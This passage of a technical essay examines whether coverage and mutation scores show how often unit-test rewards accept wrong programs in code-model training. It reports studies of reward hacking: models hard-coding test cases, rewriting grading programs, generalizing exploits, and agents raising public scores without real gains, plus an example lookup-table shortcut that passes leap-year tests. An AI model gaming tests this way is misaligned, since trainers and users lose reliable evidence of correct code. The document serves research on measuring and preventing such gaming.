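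The first large study, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), found that test suites that killed more mutants also detected more of 357 real bugs, even after controlling for coverage. But it did not control for the number of tests in a suite, and a larger suite tends to kill more mutants and catch more bugs simply because it has more tests.

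### How suite size can create a correlation

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how test suite size affects coverage. They drew 31,000 random suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs and compared each suite's coverage with its mutation score. They used no real bugs, and they treated any mutant that the developers' full suite missed as equivalent to the original program.

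They reported Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Here, τ is the share of suite pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also has the higher mutation score, minus the share in which it has the lower score. A τ of 0.8 means the two measures rank 90% of pairs the same way. Without controlling for suite size, they found a τ between coverage and raw mutation score of 0.79 to 0.95 in all five programs. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ fell to about zero for the date library Joda Time and to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents.

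The leap-year function shows how size can produce such a correlation. Suppose the possible tests are the 400 years from 1601 to 2000. The buggy program is wrong only on 1992, and the mutant that drops the 400-year exception is wrong only on 2000, so a test that kills the mutant can't reveal the bug. If we draw many random suites, half with 40 tests and half with 200, 43% of the suites that kill the mutant also reveal the bug, compared with 24% of the suites that don't kill it.

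Killing the mutant seems to predict revealing the bug only because a suite of 200 tests is more likely than a suite of 40 to include any given year. About 10% of the suites of 40 reveal the bug and about 50% of the suites of 200 do, whether or not they kill the mutant. Suite size is a confounder, meaning a variable that influences both of the quantities being compared and so makes them appear related.

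Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, looked for the same effect with 231 real bugs in Java programs and 68 in C programs. For each bug, they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 suites of random size, then another 10,000 at each of a range of fixed sizes. Most correlations between mutation score and bug detection fell between 0.35 and 0.75 when suite size varied, but the correlations dropped to roughly 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed.

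They also found a likely reason for the weak correlations. For half of the bugs, at least one mutant failed on almost exactly the same tests as the bug, but fewer than 1% of all mutants resembled a bug this closely. The mutation score counts every mutant equally, so these few relevant mutants have little effect on it.

### The dispute about fixing the size

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that test suite size is not a confounder and that researchers should not hold it fixed. Developers write tests to exercise behaviour, not to reach a certain number, and the size of the suite is a result of that. If trying to cover more code leads a developer to write more tests, and those tests catch more bugs, then holding size fixed removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

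They also make a statistical objection. A suite either detects a bug or doesn't, and a yes-or-no variable can't correlate perfectly with a continuous one. If the score follows a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the bug, the largest possible correlation is

r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. This gives 0.80 when half of the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

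Fixing the suite size often pushes p, the probability that a suite detects the bug, close to 0 or 1. For one bug in the Closure compiler, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool reveal it. A random suite with 10% of the pool therefore detects the bug 91% of the time, and the correlation between score and detection can't exceed 0.56. The observed value was 0.31, which is weak on the usual scale but more than half of the maximum. For 15% of the bugs, the maximum at that suite size is below 0.1. Chen and colleagues also point to a bug for which fixing the size raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70, though the correlation should have fallen if size were a confounder.

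The objection shows that the figures of 0.05 to 0.20 understate the relationship, but not by how much. The causal question matters less to a trainer who receives a finished suite and wants to know how many wrong programs it accepts. The score is informative for this purpose even if it only reflects the number of tests, but in that case counting the tests would be just as informative and take much less computation than running mutants.

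Chen and colleagues also compared the criteria as ways to choose tests. They built some suites from the developers' tests by adding only tests that covered new code, and others by adding only tests that killed a new mutant. Both kinds of suite detected more bugs than random suites of the same size. Choosing by coverage did at least as well as choosing by mutants until the suite reached the maximum coverage. After that, choosing more tests by mutants improved bug detection more than choosing them at random or starting a new round of selection by coverage.

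### Most of the benefit comes at high scores

The correlation between mutation score and bug detection can be weak overall even if the effect is strong at one end of the scale. Papadakis and colleagues compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. Among the bugs that the high-scoring suites were statistically significantly more likely to detect, the improvement in the probability of detection averaged 11% for Java and 46% for C. There was no significant improvement for 40% of the Java bugs and 13% of the C bugs.

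Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*. Suites began to detect significantly more real bugs only once their scores were fairly high, and strong mutation detected the most bugs of the four criteria compared. Raising a suite's mutation score from 50% to 60% may therefore improve a reward only a little, and much less than killing the last surviving mutants might. Model-written suites often already score in the upper range, with means of 84% to 96% in Al-Ahmad and colleagues' Python study.

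Titcheu Chekam and colleagues also criticize earlier studies for measuring coverage on the fixed program and assuming it would be similar on the buggy one, which they show isn't always true. A trainer who measures a suite on the reference solution makes the same assumption about every program the policy submits.

### Tests written by language models

The studies above used tests written by people or by older test-generation tools. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, repeated the analysis with tests from 11 language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 settings.

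The study used 318 methods (functions belonging to a class) from Defects4J, each with a buggy and a fixed version. For each method, every setting generated one suite from the fixed code and another from the buggy code, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. The prompt contained the method and some of the surrounding code, such as the class's constructor and field names.

The main analysis uses the suites written from fixed code. The researchers drew 100 methods at random with their suites, averaged the suites' scores, and calculated the share of the 100 bugs that the suites detected. They did this 1,000 times. They also calculated an average score and a detection rate for each of the 13 settings and correlated the two across settings. The table gives the scores' Pearson correlations with bug detection.

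| Measure | Random draws, all models mixed | Across the 13 settings | Across settings, 10 tests per suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Branch coverage | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Normalized mutation score | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Models whose tests had higher branch coverage or killed more mutants also detected more bugs. The normalized mutation score, which ignores mutants in code that the tests never run, did not correlate significantly with bug detection across settings. This suggests that part of the difference between models comes from how much of the method their tests run.

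When the researchers drew suites from a single model, the correlations were weak for every measure, and those for coverage were typically below 0.2. Each model wrote only one suite per method from the fixed code, so this analysis compares suites for different methods. A model was not much more likely to catch the bugs in methods for which its suites scored higher.

With only 13 settings, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96, and the 0.62 for statement coverage has one of about 0.10 to 0.87. The relationship is probably real, but the data don't establish that branch coverage predicts bug detection better than statement coverage. The settings aren't fully independent, since some are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. Pooling all branches or mutants before calculating a percentage, which gives long methods more weight, lowered the correlations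 to 0.54 for branch coverage and 0.62 for raw mutation score. All the code is Java, and the models may have seen the developers' tests for these bugs during training.

In Zhao and colleagues' study, suite size correlated only weakly with mutation score and bug detection, and fixing it at 3, 5 or 10 tests left the correlations for branch coverage and raw mutation score at 0.68 or higher. They attribute the difference from earlier studies to how the suites were made. A model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas suites drawn at random from a whole project's tests reach more code with each added test. In Python, Al-Ahmad and colleagues found a negative correlation between mutation score and the number of test functions (r = −0.31), possibly because models write longer suites for complicated classes, which are also harder to test well.

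### When the code behind the tests is wrong

When the models wrote suites from buggy code, however, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even across settings. The models often mistook the bug for intended behaviour. For example, one buggy method wrongly reports a difference between two pieces of text that have the same letters but different Java types. A model given this method wrote a test that required the wrong answer, but it wrote one that required the right answer when given the fixed method.

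Mutation testing does not apply when the original code contains the bug. It requires a suite that passes on that code, so the tester would have to discard the tests that expose the bug.

Trainers usually have a reference solution, but it may be wrong. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used their test-generation framework, EvalPlus, to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+, and found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One of these solutions checks whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the mistake. The favourable correlations that Zhao and colleagues found therefore apply only to tasks whose reference solution someone has checked.

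### Ranking pipelines, tasks and suites

The evidence supports using branch coverage or raw mutation score to choose which model and prompt should write the tests for thousands of tasks, provided that each combination of model and prompt writes tests for the same tasks and the trainer uses the same mutation operators throughout.

The evidence is weaker for using the scores to rank tasks in a finished training set and drop those with low-scoring suites. This use resembles the single-model analysis, in which the correlations were weak. The evidence is also weak for choosing between two suites of the same size for one task, where the figures from Papadakis and colleagues apply. A suite with an exceptionally high score is still probably the better choice.

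The scores probably predict bug detection better for pipelines than for single suites because of averaging. Whether one suite catches one bug depends on a few particular inputs, and most mutants are unrelated to those inputs. Over 318 methods, much of this chance variation cancels out, so the average mostly reflects how thoroughly each model tests. A trainer can use the average score to choose a test writer, and look at the surviving mutants on individual tasks to find inputs to add.

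### Judging tests by the wrong programs that models write

Bugs in Defects4J come from human developers, but Liu and colleagues compared coverage and mutants on wrong programs from language models. Their extended suite has 764 tests per problem on average, compared with 9.6 in HumanEval. Because such a large suite is slow to run, they looked for a small subset that would do nearly as well. They tried three ways of choosing which tests to add to the original ones:

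- Branch coverage: the subset covers every branch of the reference solution that the full suite covers.
- Killed mutants: the subset kills every mutant that the full suite kills.
- Killed samples: the subset rejects every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects. The researchers left out the programs of the model under evaluation, so the subset could not be fitted to its mistakes.

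They then ran each subset on programs from 19 models, with one program per model for each problem. The table below converts their published pass rates into numbers of programs. The second column counts the programs that passed HumanEval's tests but failed the full extended suite, and the other columns show how many of these each subset caught.

| Model | Wrong programs that passed HumanEval | Caught by coverage subset | Caught by mutant subset | Caught by sample subset |
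|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| ChatGPT | 16 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| StarCoder | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| All 19 models | 105 | 19 | 26 | 95 |

The mutant subset kills the same mutants as the full suite, so it has the same mutation score. But it missed 79 of the 105 wrong programs that the full suite caught. A trainer could not have learned from mutation score or branch coverage that the full suite was much stronger.

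The sample subset had about 14 tests per problem, compared with 11.3 for the coverage subset and 11.4 for the mutant subset, but its larger size doesn't explain its advantage. It caught about 23 wrong programs for each test it added per problem, compared with about 14 for the mutant subset and 11 for the coverage subset.

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that most suites reduced using mutants kept their ability to detect human bugs, while suites reduced using coverage lost much of it. HumanEval's own tests probably already killed most of the mutants in the HumanEval experiment, since Kiele and colleagues later found that they killed at least 83% of rule-based mutants. Few more tests were needed to kill the rest, and those tests missed many of the models' mistakes.

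The sample subset had an advantage because some of the 19 models come from the same family, such as the three sizes of CodeGen, and may share mistakes. The models also date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. A trainer who copied the method would need new samples from models similar to the policy.

In the same data, the wrong-accept rate varies widely with the model that wrote the programs. The full suite rejected GPT-4's programs for 39 of the 164 problems, and HumanEval's tests accepted 20 of those 39, or 51%. For StarCoder, a weaker model, they accepted 8 of 116 wrong programs, or 7%. The tests and their mutation score were the same for both models. GPT-4's wrong programs were presumably closer to correct and failed on rarer inputs. If the same happens as a policy improves during training, its wrong programs will become harder for a fixed suite to catch.

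### Bugs that do not depend on the tests

In all of these experiments, the wrong programs existed before anyone measured the tests against them, and none of their authors had been rewarded for passing the tests. The correlations are therefore evidence about a policy whose mistakes don't depend on the tests. For such a policy, the pipeline with the higher raw mutation score probably lets fewer wrong programs through.

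A correlation between mutation score and bug detection doesn't determine the wrong-accept rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose three pipelines have mutation scores of 70%, 80% and 90%. The correlation is 1 if they detect 20%, 30% and 40% of the bugs, and also 1 if they detect 75%, 85% and 95%. The best pipeline accepts 60% of the wrong programs in the first case and 5% in the second.

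Human bugs also do not include special-casing. The four-test suite would rate as excellent in a study of human leap-year bugs, even with a thousand more such bugs added, but the lookup `y in (1996, 2000)` would still pass it. Testing whether the ranking of pipelines holds for such programs requires experiments in which programs are kept only because they pass the tests.

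## When programs are selected because they pass

Training on a unit-test reward reinforces only the attempts that pass, so the mistakes that remain are the ones the tests miss. Even if every attempt is honest, this violates the third assumption behind mutation testing, that the author did not choose the mistakes with the tests or their results in view.

### How many of the rewarded programs are wrong

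Let c be the share of the policy's attempts at a task that are correct, and f the policy's wrong-accept rate on that task. (This f is a number, unlike the functions f in the earlier bound.) If every correct program passes, a share c of all attempts deserves its reward and a share (1 − c)f does not, so

wrong share of rewarded programs = (1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f).

Suppose f is 5%. A policy that is right on 30% of its attempts earns rewards for 30 correct and 3.5 wrong programs out of every 100, so about 10% of the rewarded programs are wrong. A policy that is right on 2% of its attempts earns rewards for 2 correct and 4.9 wrong programs, so 71% are wrong. The table gives the percentage of rewarded programs that are wrong for other values.

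| Attempts that are correct (c) | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% | 32% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| 2% | 33% | 71% | 91% |

If a fraction c of the policy's programs are correct and a fraction f of the wrong ones pass, the suite rewards f(1 − c)/c wrong programs for each correct one. Halving f halves this ratio, but a drop in c from 30% to 2% multiplies it by 21. A trainer who wants at most 5% of the rewarded programs to be wrong needs f below 2.3% when c is 30%, and below 0.11% when c is 2%. Even if the policy's mistakes were distributed like the mutants, the suite would have to kill all of about 2,800 freshly drawn mutants to show with 95% confidence that f is below 0.11%.

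The trainer sees only the pass rate, c + (1 − c)f, and doesn't know c, the share of attempts that are correct. If 7% of the attempts at a task pass and the wrong-accept rate f is 5%, then c is only about 2%, and most of the passes are wrong. A pass rate close to f is therefore a reason to distrust a task. False rejections also raise the share of passes that are wrong. At c = 30% and f = 5%, that share rises from 10% to 19% if the tests reject half of the correct programs.

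### What happens when selection repeats

Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every passing program and then rescales the weights to sum to 100%. Real training is more complicated, but within a group, GRPO also gives a wrong program the same score as a correct one if both pass. The table starts from a policy with c = 30% and f = 5%.

| Round | Correct | Wrong but passing | Wrong and failing | Wrong share of passing programs | Wrong-accept rate |
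|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 10.4% | 5% |
| 1 | 44.9% | 5.2% | 49.8% | 10.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 71.7% | 8.4% | 19.9% | 10.4% | 30% |
| 5 | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 63% |

The policy improves a great deal, but the share of its passing programs that are wrong stays the same, because the reward doesn't distinguish a correct program from a wrong one that passes. The wrong-accept rate climbs towards 100% because training removes the wrong programs that fail the tests and keeps those that pass. By the end, the tests miss nearly every remaining mistake. A mutation score can at best estimate the 5% wrong-accept rate in the first row.

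Within each task, the share of passing programs that are wrong stays fixed, but the share across several tasks can still rise without the policy finding any new shortcut. Suppose 50% of attempts at an easy task and 2% of attempts at a hard one are correct, and 5% of the wrong programs for each task pass the tests. Before training, the hard task contributes few of the passing programs, and 12% of all passing programs are wrong. Once every attempt at both tasks passes, the hard task contributes half of the passing programs, and 38% of them are wrong overall.

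The wrong share of a single task can grow only if the policy starts writing wrong programs that it hardly wrote before. Reweighting alone can't cause this, because it never adds a program that the policy doesn't already sample. Training a neural network can, because the network uses the same parameters for every task, so rewarding a lookup table on one task may make lookup tables more likely on others.

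Suppose that, on the task with c = 30%, 3.5% of attempts pass despite honest mistakes and, at first, another 0.1% are passing lookups. Then 11% of passing programs are wrong. If rewards on other tasks raised passing lookups to 5% of attempts and c stayed the same, 22% would be wrong. Correct habits also spread between tasks and could lower this share instead, so experiments are needed to determine the net effect.

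### Automated program repair

Automated program repair was the first large test of optimization against test suites. A repair tool takes a buggy program and a suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. It tries many small edits, called patches, and accepts a patch if the whole suite passes. GenProg, a well-known early tool, deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, and builds new patches from those that pass the most tests.

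GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 of the 105. Of two similar tools, RSRepair had correct patches for 2 of 24 bugs and AE for 3 of 105. Part of the problem was that some tests ignored the program's output and checked only whether it exited without an error code. For 37 of GenProg's 55 bugs, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite.

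Most of the patches that gave the right output on those inputs were still wrong. Of 110 such patches from GenProg, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion or an early exit. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove behaviour, by deleting code, making an `if` condition always true or always false, or inserting a return. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three earlier tools.

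Kali's edits closely resemble standard mutation operators, which also delete statements and replace conditions with constants. If a repair tool can delete a feature and still pass the tests, a mutant made by deleting the same feature from the fixed program would probably survive. Mutation score should therefore be most informative about an optimizer like GenProg, which can only rearrange or remove existing code. It is less informative about a language model, which can write a lookup table of expected outputs.

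Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg on the bugs for which it had produced wrong patches, after correcting the test scripts and adding tests that exposed each wrong patch. This time GenProg produced no patches. Either its search space contained no correct patch for these bugs or its search was too inefficient to find one. In the formula, c was at or near zero, so nearly every reward went to a wrong patch as long as wrong patches could pass.

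Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the passing patches for two later tools, SPR and Prophet, which can make a wider range of edits. They used 69 of the same 105 bugs, because the other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes in behaviour. For 45 of the 69, none of the sets of edits they tried contained a correct patch. For the other 24, each set contained at most four correct patches, and typically hundreds to a thousand times as many patches that passed.

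The exception was the programming language php, where passing patches outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute this to its test suite, which has about ten times as many tests as that of any other program in the study. Their explanation is plausible, but php is a single program and may differ from the others in more than its tests. Even at a ratio of ten to one, about 90% of the passing patches would be wrong.

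Allowing the tools more kinds of edit meant that their search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but the tools then often fixed fewer bugs. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and they more often found a wrong patch that passed the tests before they found a correct one.

Both tools did well when they used information other than the tests. Prophet first tries the patches that most resemble successful human ones, and SPR orders patches by hand-written rules. The basic set of edits included a correct patch for 19 bugs. The first patch to pass was correct for 15 of them with Prophet's ordering and for 11 with SPR's, even though wrong passing patches far outnumbered correct ones. A better ordering acts like a higher c without changing the tests.

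A language model has learned from far more human code than Prophet, so it starts with a much higher c on most tasks. The very high shares of wrong patches among those that pass in program repair are therefore a poor guide to those tasks, but they may be a better guide to tasks that a policy almost never solves. Repair tools developed after Prophet still produced many wrong patches that passed. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, collected 638 passing patches from 14 tools, of which human analysts had labelled 381 (60%) as wrong. Ye and colleagues found that another 10, which the tools' developers had judged correct, were also wrong.

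### Whether better coverage led to better patches

If coverage measures how hard a reward is to game, program repair tools should produce better patches when they optimize against test suites with higher coverage. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether they do.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran two program-repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 998 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for a course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a test generator produced most of the other to reach full branch coverage on a reference solution. The repair tools used the instructor's tests and had to produce patches that passed all of them, but the median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the other suite.

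Smith and colleagues also gave the tools random subsets with 25%, 50% or 75% of the instructor's tests. Patches produced with more tests did better on the other suite. The researchers describe this as an effect of coverage, but they varied the number of tests and did not measure line or branch coverage for these subsets.

When the tools instead used the generated suite for the repair and the instructor's tests for grading, the patches did much worse. The generated suite was the weaker guide even though it has full branch coverage on the reference and slightly more tests. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the instructor's tests may simply be harder to pass. But it suggests that a suite written from the task description can constrain an optimizer more than one written to cover the reference.

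The students' own fixes failed held-out tests about as often as the tools' patches did. The students could submit as often as they liked and learned only how many of the instructor's tests had passed. Like a policy under training, they got repeated feedback from tests they couldn't see.

Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, using 357 bugs in five large Java projects from Defects4J. They measured coverage properly and controlled for other differences between the suites. Motwani (2021) summarizes the results in *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*. Depending on the tool, between 13.8% and 41.6% of the patches passed an independent suite. Larger suites led to better patches and suites with higher coverage led to worse ones, but both effects were extremely small.

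The two studies agree that more tests help a little. They seem to conflict on coverage mainly because Smith and colleagues used the number of tests as a stand-in for it. In other experiments on real-world software, repairs tended to cause fewer regressions (new faults in behaviour that used to work) as statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score rose, and the trend was clearest for statement coverage. Regressions are only one way a patch can be wrong, since a patch can also leave everything else working and still not fix the bug.

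Together, the results give little reason to expect that raising coverage alone will greatly reduce the number of wrong patches an optimizer finds. There is less evidence either way for mutation score.

### Training on three tests or on a hundred

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of training the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on the same 250 MBPP tasks. In one arm, a program earned the reward by passing the task's original tests, about 3 per task. In the other, it had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both arms used GRPO with groups of 8 programs for 400 training steps, and each ran with five random seeds. The researcher fixed the main analyses before collecting the data.

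The trained models were then scored with the extra tests on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Models trained on the larger suites had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The researcher had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points was acceptable, and the upper end of the interval is about half that.

That is reassuring but not conclusive, because training improved both arms by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be a large share of that gain.

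The rewards during training differed much more, with programs in the three-test arm earning the reward 8.37 points more often than those in the other arm. About 15% of the rewarded programs in the three-test arm failed the extra tests. Not all of these were wrong, because some of the extra tests were faulty, used invalid inputs or enforced a different convention, and some programs only ran out of time. The researcher checked all 2,821 of them against written rules and confirmed that 48% were wrong. So roughly 7% of the rewarded programs in this arm were wrong, and training on them had no detectable effect on the held-out tasks.

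### Predicting the wrong rewards before training

Before training, the researcher sampled 16 programs per task from the model. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the audit recorded the share that failed the extra ones for each task. If we count every program that fails the extra tests as wrong, this is the share of wrong programs in the selection formula, measured on the initial policy. Pure reweighting would not change this share for any task, so the audit should predict which tasks will reward wrong code during training.

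The audit's score predicted well how often a task would reward wrong programs during training. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between the score and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. On the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the other 173. About half of the wrong rewards came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

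Sixteen samples are few, and programs generated during training revealed gaps in 74 tasks that the audit had found clean. The audit also needs a second, much stronger suite to recognize wrong programs. Its wrong programs come from the policy rather than from mutation operators, so the correlation supports sampling the policy but does not show that mutation score would have predicted the same thing.

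### Selected or learned

In 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs received positive scores. If the policy had learned to exploit the gaps in the tests, the share of rewards going to wrong programs should have grown during training. It was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise.

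The wrong answers also existed before training. The researcher took 11 persistent gaps, each with a characteristic wrong output, and sampled programs from untrained models. For 9 of the 11, the characteristic output was at least as common among samples that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones as it was after training. On the task with the largest persistent gap, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different. A policy that had settled on one trick would probably have repeated it. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

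Two other small models gave similar results. The rank correlation between the audit and the rewards was 0.81 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and 0.70 for Llama 3.2 1B. To check whether exploitation takes longer to appear, the researcher trained both models for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm, and the share of wrong rewards did not grow. The check was sensitive enough for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

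These results fit the reweighting arithmetic. Training with a weak suite preserved mistakes the models were already making and did not introduce new kinds. However, the models are very small by current standards, and the tasks are short exercises. A model this small may rarely write code that special-cases a test, which would leave few or no such programs for the reward to select.

### Wrong fixes in the data that trained coding agents

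Rajan has audited three public collections of programs that larger models wrote and developers kept because they passed their tests. The first holds the SWE-smith trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, and the second holds the trajectories used to train R2EGym-32B. The third, Open-SWE-Traces, is a set of rewarded attempts that NVIDIA released in October 2026.

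For each task, a model wrote a script that ran the changed code on a range of inputs, some taken from the task's description. Rajan ran the script on the agent's patch and on the reference fix. When the two gave different results on an input the task describes, other models judged whether the agent's patch was wrong.

| Collection | Patches checked | Different result on a described input | Judged wrong |
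|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 169 (19.4%) | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 81 (16.7%) | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | not stated | 9 (2.3%) |

Most of the differences were harmless, such as a different order or format. The first two rows exclude patches identical to the reference fix. If the checked patches are typical, including the identical ones would lower the rates to about 6.4% for SWE-smith and 4.6% for R2E-Gym.

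No person labelled these patches, and the rates depend on the model that judged them. A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 SWE-smith patches were wrong and flagged 32 others as wrong, so the rate could be from 6.4% to 10.5%. A later pass over the rest of the SWE-smith data brought the total to 324 confirmed wrong fixes in 5,016 trajectories, again about 6.5%.

Some of these patches special-case the tests, such as one that skips the exact position in a nested data structure that the test checks. Many others look like ordinary incomplete work. One removed the check that a login service uses an encrypted connection. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain despite a setting meant to prevent that. Of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces, seven were partial fixes or broke something else. The other two came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch that ignored the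 request still earned the reward.

These percentages are the shares of kept programs that were wrong, and the wrong-accept rate, f, could be quite different. A wrong share of 6.9% implies an f of about 2% if the agent was right on 20% of its attempts, and about 17% if it was right on 70%. The audit did not measure how often the agent was right, so the wrong share alone doesn't show how strong the suites are.

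Rajan also checked programs from current models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with a public leaderboard. Among the five highest-scoring models with downloadable patches, 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong by a strict standard, which required a difference shown by running the code and the agreement of three model reviews. Rajan calls this a lower bound. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined, but it used different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong. These estimates are so far apart that it is still very uncertain how often strong models' passing programs are wrong.

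### Evidence that models learn shortcuts

Optimization can raise the share of wrong results when a capable model sees its scores and tries again. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs in which agents built on three frontier models improved graphics processor code and general algorithms step by step. The agents saw their scores on public tasks, and the researchers checked the results on hidden tasks.

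In 73.8% of the GPU optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones, the public score improved without any gain on the unseen tasks. The share of such cases rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

The model's parameters stayed the same, so this is search, not training. It still differs from reweighting, because an agent that sees a result can write a program it would not have written before. The scores also measure performance, so an agent can keep raising its score after its program passes, and many of the hollow gains may come from honest tuning to the public tasks.

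*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites several training experiments with deliberately exploitable rewards. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied models that hard-code known test cases, and Wu and Tang (2026) studied models that rewrite the program that grades them. Egashira and colleagues (2026) planted persistent false positives in the reward for arithmetic tasks, and training stalled or collapsed depending on which wrong answers the checker accepted. Rajan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models learned reward hacking in production coding environments and then became more broadly misaligned, behaving harmfully outside the coding tasks. The gaps that MBPP's tests happen to leave are evidently a milder case.

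EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* suggests that the tendency to generalize a shortcut varies between model families. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and a secure checker for comparison. Under reinforcement learning, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the weak checkers very slowly, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The gap between the two checkers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Much of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that thin tests missed, as in the MBPP experiment.

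The group then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still exploited the checker in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Training on some exploits led GPT-OSS to use others it had not been trained on, so a model like it meets the condition that reweighting lacks.

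The same test suites, with the same coverage and mutation score, could therefore be fairly safe for one model and much less safe for another. A trainer can tell which case applies by sampling programs before and during training and measuring, for each task, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Reweighting alone doesn't change that share, so a steady rise within individual tasks suggests that the model has learned a shortcut.

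## Measuring with an attacker instead of a mutation operator

Samples from a policy show which wrong programs it writes now. To find out what the tests would accept from a policy that had learned to look for shortcuts, a trainer can tell a capable model to cheat. The attack rate is the share of tasks on which a named attacker, with a stated budget and information, writes a wrong program that passes the tests.

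By this definition, Kiele and colleagues measured an attack rate of 87.8% on HumanEval, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the attacker, one attempt per problem and the tests in the prompt.

### One wrong program is enough

A mutation tool samples programs close to the reference solution and measures the share that the tests reject, whereas an attacker can try any program and needs only one incorrect one that passes. The four leap-year tests kill all 17 mutants, a perfect mutation score. But an attacker who has read those tests can write `y in (1996, 2000)` on the first attempt, so the attack rate on this task is 100%, the worst possible.

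The attack rate also depends on the budget. Let s be the chance that one attempt produces a wrong program that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^n.

If each attempt succeeds with probability s = 5%, at least one of 16 attempts (the size of Li and colleagues' training groups) succeeds 56% of the time, and at least one of 59 succeeds 95% of the time. Giving an attacker more attempts therefore raises the attack rate, while running more mutants from the same operators only makes the mutation score more precise.

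*Before the Model Learns the Bug*, which studies checkers with deliberate bugs, shows how few tries an attacker can need. In one experiment, a search's only feedback was whether each answer earned the reward. With a buggy arithmetic checker, the search found a rewarded wrong answer within two tries in 94 of 100 trials, and within four tries in all 100. It drew from a fixed pool of prepared answers, so exploiting a real checker would probably take more tries.

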